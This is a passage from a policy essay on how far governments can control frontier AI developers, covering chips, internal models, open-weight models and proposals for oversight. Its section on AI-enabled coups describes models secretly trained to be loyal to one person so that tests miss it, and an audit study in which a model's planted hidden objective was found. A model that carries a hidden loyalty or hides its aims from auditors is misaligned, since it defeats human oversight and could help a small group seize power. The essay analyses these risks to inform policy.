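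After a quarrel with a developer, a government could go on using a copy of the old model, but jhallard estimates that it would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. That might be acceptable for office work but would be much riskier in cyberwarfare, where an opponent with a slightly better model could have a large advantage.

### Expertise, lobbying and law

AI developers already pay far more than the government can. Most American civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, also blames the government's difficulty recruiting on slow hiring and the rules that make officials sell investments. An engineer with valuable shares in a developer might have to sell them to join the agency that oversees it.

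More capable AI could increase developers' advantage over the officials who regulate them. A developer could have thousands of copies of its best model draft legal arguments, look for gaps in new rules and write to legislators, while officials waited for permission to use an older version. But officials can use AI too, and it may help them more because they are short of experts. They would do well to check a developer's claims with a competitor's model, since the developer's own model might be biased in its favour.

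Better arguments are also of limited use against an order that takes effect immediately, like the June letter. They are more useful to a developer trying to prevent a law or delay a judgment.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and this delay matters more when the model helps with research. Suppose a developer keeps each new model to itself for six months, and the model doubles the speed of its work. By the time officials examine the model at release, the developer has made progress that would previously have taken a year.

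The voluntary American review covers only the last 30 days before release, so it may begin long after the developer starts using the model. It may never begin if the developer does not release its best model and sells only the products that the model designs.

The government could require developers to report on their internal models, as California already does, and place inspectors inside the largest ones. Employees could warn officials if the law protected them. These measures would make it harder to hide a model, but officials would still need to test it themselves to know what it can do. They would have to begin testing when the company starts using the model.

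### Using AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the most extreme possibility, that a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse. If AI systems did that work instead, the group could succeed with much less human help.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey one leader. Someone might secretly train a model to be loyal to a particular person in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The plotters could be a company's executives, but they could also be a president or generals.

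Aschenbrenner thinks it quite plausible that an individual chief executive with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could overthrow the US government. He adds that employees could not stop the chief executive, because AI would already have replaced most of them.

For this scenario to happen, a very intelligent model would also need control of weapons, essential computer systems or people willing to follow its instructions. A government can therefore reduce the risk by limiting what it automates and by keeping people in positions where they can refuse orders. The ban on outside changes in NSPM-11 would help against a company that tried to take over a military system remotely, but not against a developer that had trained a secret loyalty into the model before delivery.

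Auditors might find such a loyalty. In an Anthropic experiment (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025), three of four teams found a hidden aim that other researchers had planted in a model. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's parameters and training data. This is a good reason for governments to demand that access, though a more capable model might hide its aims better.

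### Chips and data centres

Training is the easiest stage for a state to see and limit. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves. Developers need them in large numbers:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would therefore take about 29,000 of these chips 100 days. They would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. A government could find a site that large, inspect it and cut off its power.

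The method becomes less effective as developers learn to train models more efficiently. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the same model would need only about 450 chips four years later. The best new models would still require enormous data centres, but officials could no longer rely on this method to stop someone from reproducing an old and dangerous one.

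American controls on exports to China are the main test of whether governments can control AI developers through chips. Since October 2022 Nvidia has needed a licence to sell its most powerful chips there. It designed weaker chips for the Chinese market that stayed just below the limits, and the government then tightened the rules. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek nevertheless trained its successful V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, one of Nvidia's weaker chips.

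Smuggling further weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If these had all been H100s in one data centre, they could have finished the training run described above in about three weeks, but they went to many different buyers. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of a fake company and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of them. Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries.

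Washington has also been inconsistent. That same month Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The controls made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but nobody can say how far they delayed Chinese AI without knowing how it would have developed otherwise.

This record is only indirect evidence about a government's power over its own developers. An American company's large data centre in Texas is harder to hide than a box of smuggled chips in a foreign warehouse. Officials could also work through the few cloud companies that own many of the computers. The Cairo Review suggests that these companies may become "quasi-regulators", as Amazon did when it reportedly alerted the government to the weakness in Fable. But a cloud company might not report every partner so readily.

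### Open-weight models and moving abroad

Strictly controlling the leading developers achieves little if others soon publish similar models for anyone to download. In early 2026, jhallard estimated that American developers were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That three-month figure comes from general tests, so the gap in a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter.

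If open models trail closed ones by three months, a government that stops a dangerous closed model has about that long before criminals can download something similar. It could repair important software in that time, but probably could not pass a law. A longer delay would need the cooperation of the countries where the open developers work.

Heavy-handed control might shorten the delay. The Cairo Review argues that sudden American restrictions make Chinese open models more attractive to foreign customers, because Washington cannot withdraw them. jhallard similarly warns that researchers could take their knowledge abroad if the government took over their employer.

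A whole company would find it much harder to move abroad than its employees would. It would have to leave its data centres behind and send its trained parameters overseas, which the government could treat as an export that needs a licence. American rules also cover many chips made in other countries with American technology. Even if the company succeeded in moving, it would come under another government that might be just as eager to control it. The main danger for the United States is therefore a gradual loss of researchers and customers.

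### Abuse by the state

Some people fear government control of powerful AI more than corporate control. Aschenbrenner answers that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have limited governments for centuries, while the special arrangements for governing AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. But an army that replaced people with obedient AI systems would remove one of the safeguards he relies on, because those systems would not refuse an illegal order as a general might.

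NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The prohibition is real, but outsiders would struggle to discover a violation in a classified programme. A company's ability to refuse to take part is an additional but unreliable check, because the government can turn to a more willing competitor.

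These fears lead people to opposite conclusions. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. Adam Thierer observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution has produced calls for political control. Nationalization would transfer the executives' power to officials who might be no more trustworthy. Thierer's observation is a useful warning against panic, but some of those earlier calls were justified, such as those to control nuclear material.

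The government could also come to share the companies' interests. In June 2026 Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, according to R&D World. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested that leading developers give the United States 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). A government that owned part of these companies might hesitate to impose an expensive safety rule on them.

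But a stake of that size would not change the government's financial interest much. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, before deductions. Owning 5% of what remains would raise its share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents. Board seats, secret contracts and a shared desire to beat China would probably influence officials more.

### Preparing now and deciding later

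Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
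- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws.

Winter and Bullock recommend measures including reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, secure channels to allied governments, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They also want governments to build up their own testing and set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft. They think this would cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. Some money would be wasted if AI progress stalls, but if Aschenbrenner is right, officials would at least not have to improvise a vast project at the last minute.

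The proposal addresses the lack of capacity that hampered the cases against Google. It also fits most of the scenarios here, since officials need experts whether they want to license a developer, take it over or leave it alone. Parts of NSPM-11 resemble it, including faster hiring and a planned reserve of outside AI experts.

The strategy's weakest point is waiting until the need for regulation is clear. The evidence might emerge only through a disaster, or be held by a company that has no duty to share it. Legislators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what would trigger stricter rules, such as controlled tests showing that a model helps ordinary people make biological weapons. New powers can also outlast the reasons for them, so Conner's idea of a temporary power with court review would suit this strategy too.

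### Signs of a shift

Several observations would suggest that the state's hold is weakening:

- Agencies repeatedly renew one-year exceptions for the same company because they cannot replace it.
- Officials learn about a major new ability from a company's announcement, a leak or an accident.
- One developer pulls far ahead of the others, and the government stops enforcing rules against it.
- A developer ignores a lawful order and suffers no serious penalty.
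- Open-weight models match the best closed ones in dangerous abilities within weeks.

Other observations would suggest that it is getting stronger:

- Agencies change suppliers within weeks without disrupting important work.
- Government experts test models when developers first use them internally, and find dangers that the developers missed.
- Inspectors can account for the chips in large data centres, and smuggling falls.
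- A developer delays a profitable model because of a published rule, and a court upholds the decision.
- China and the United States agree on limits for dangerous open-weight models and check that developers obey them.

Whether formal nationalization gave the state control would depend on whether the researchers stayed and officials understood their work. If the best people left for a competitor, the government would be left with the buildings and an ageing model.
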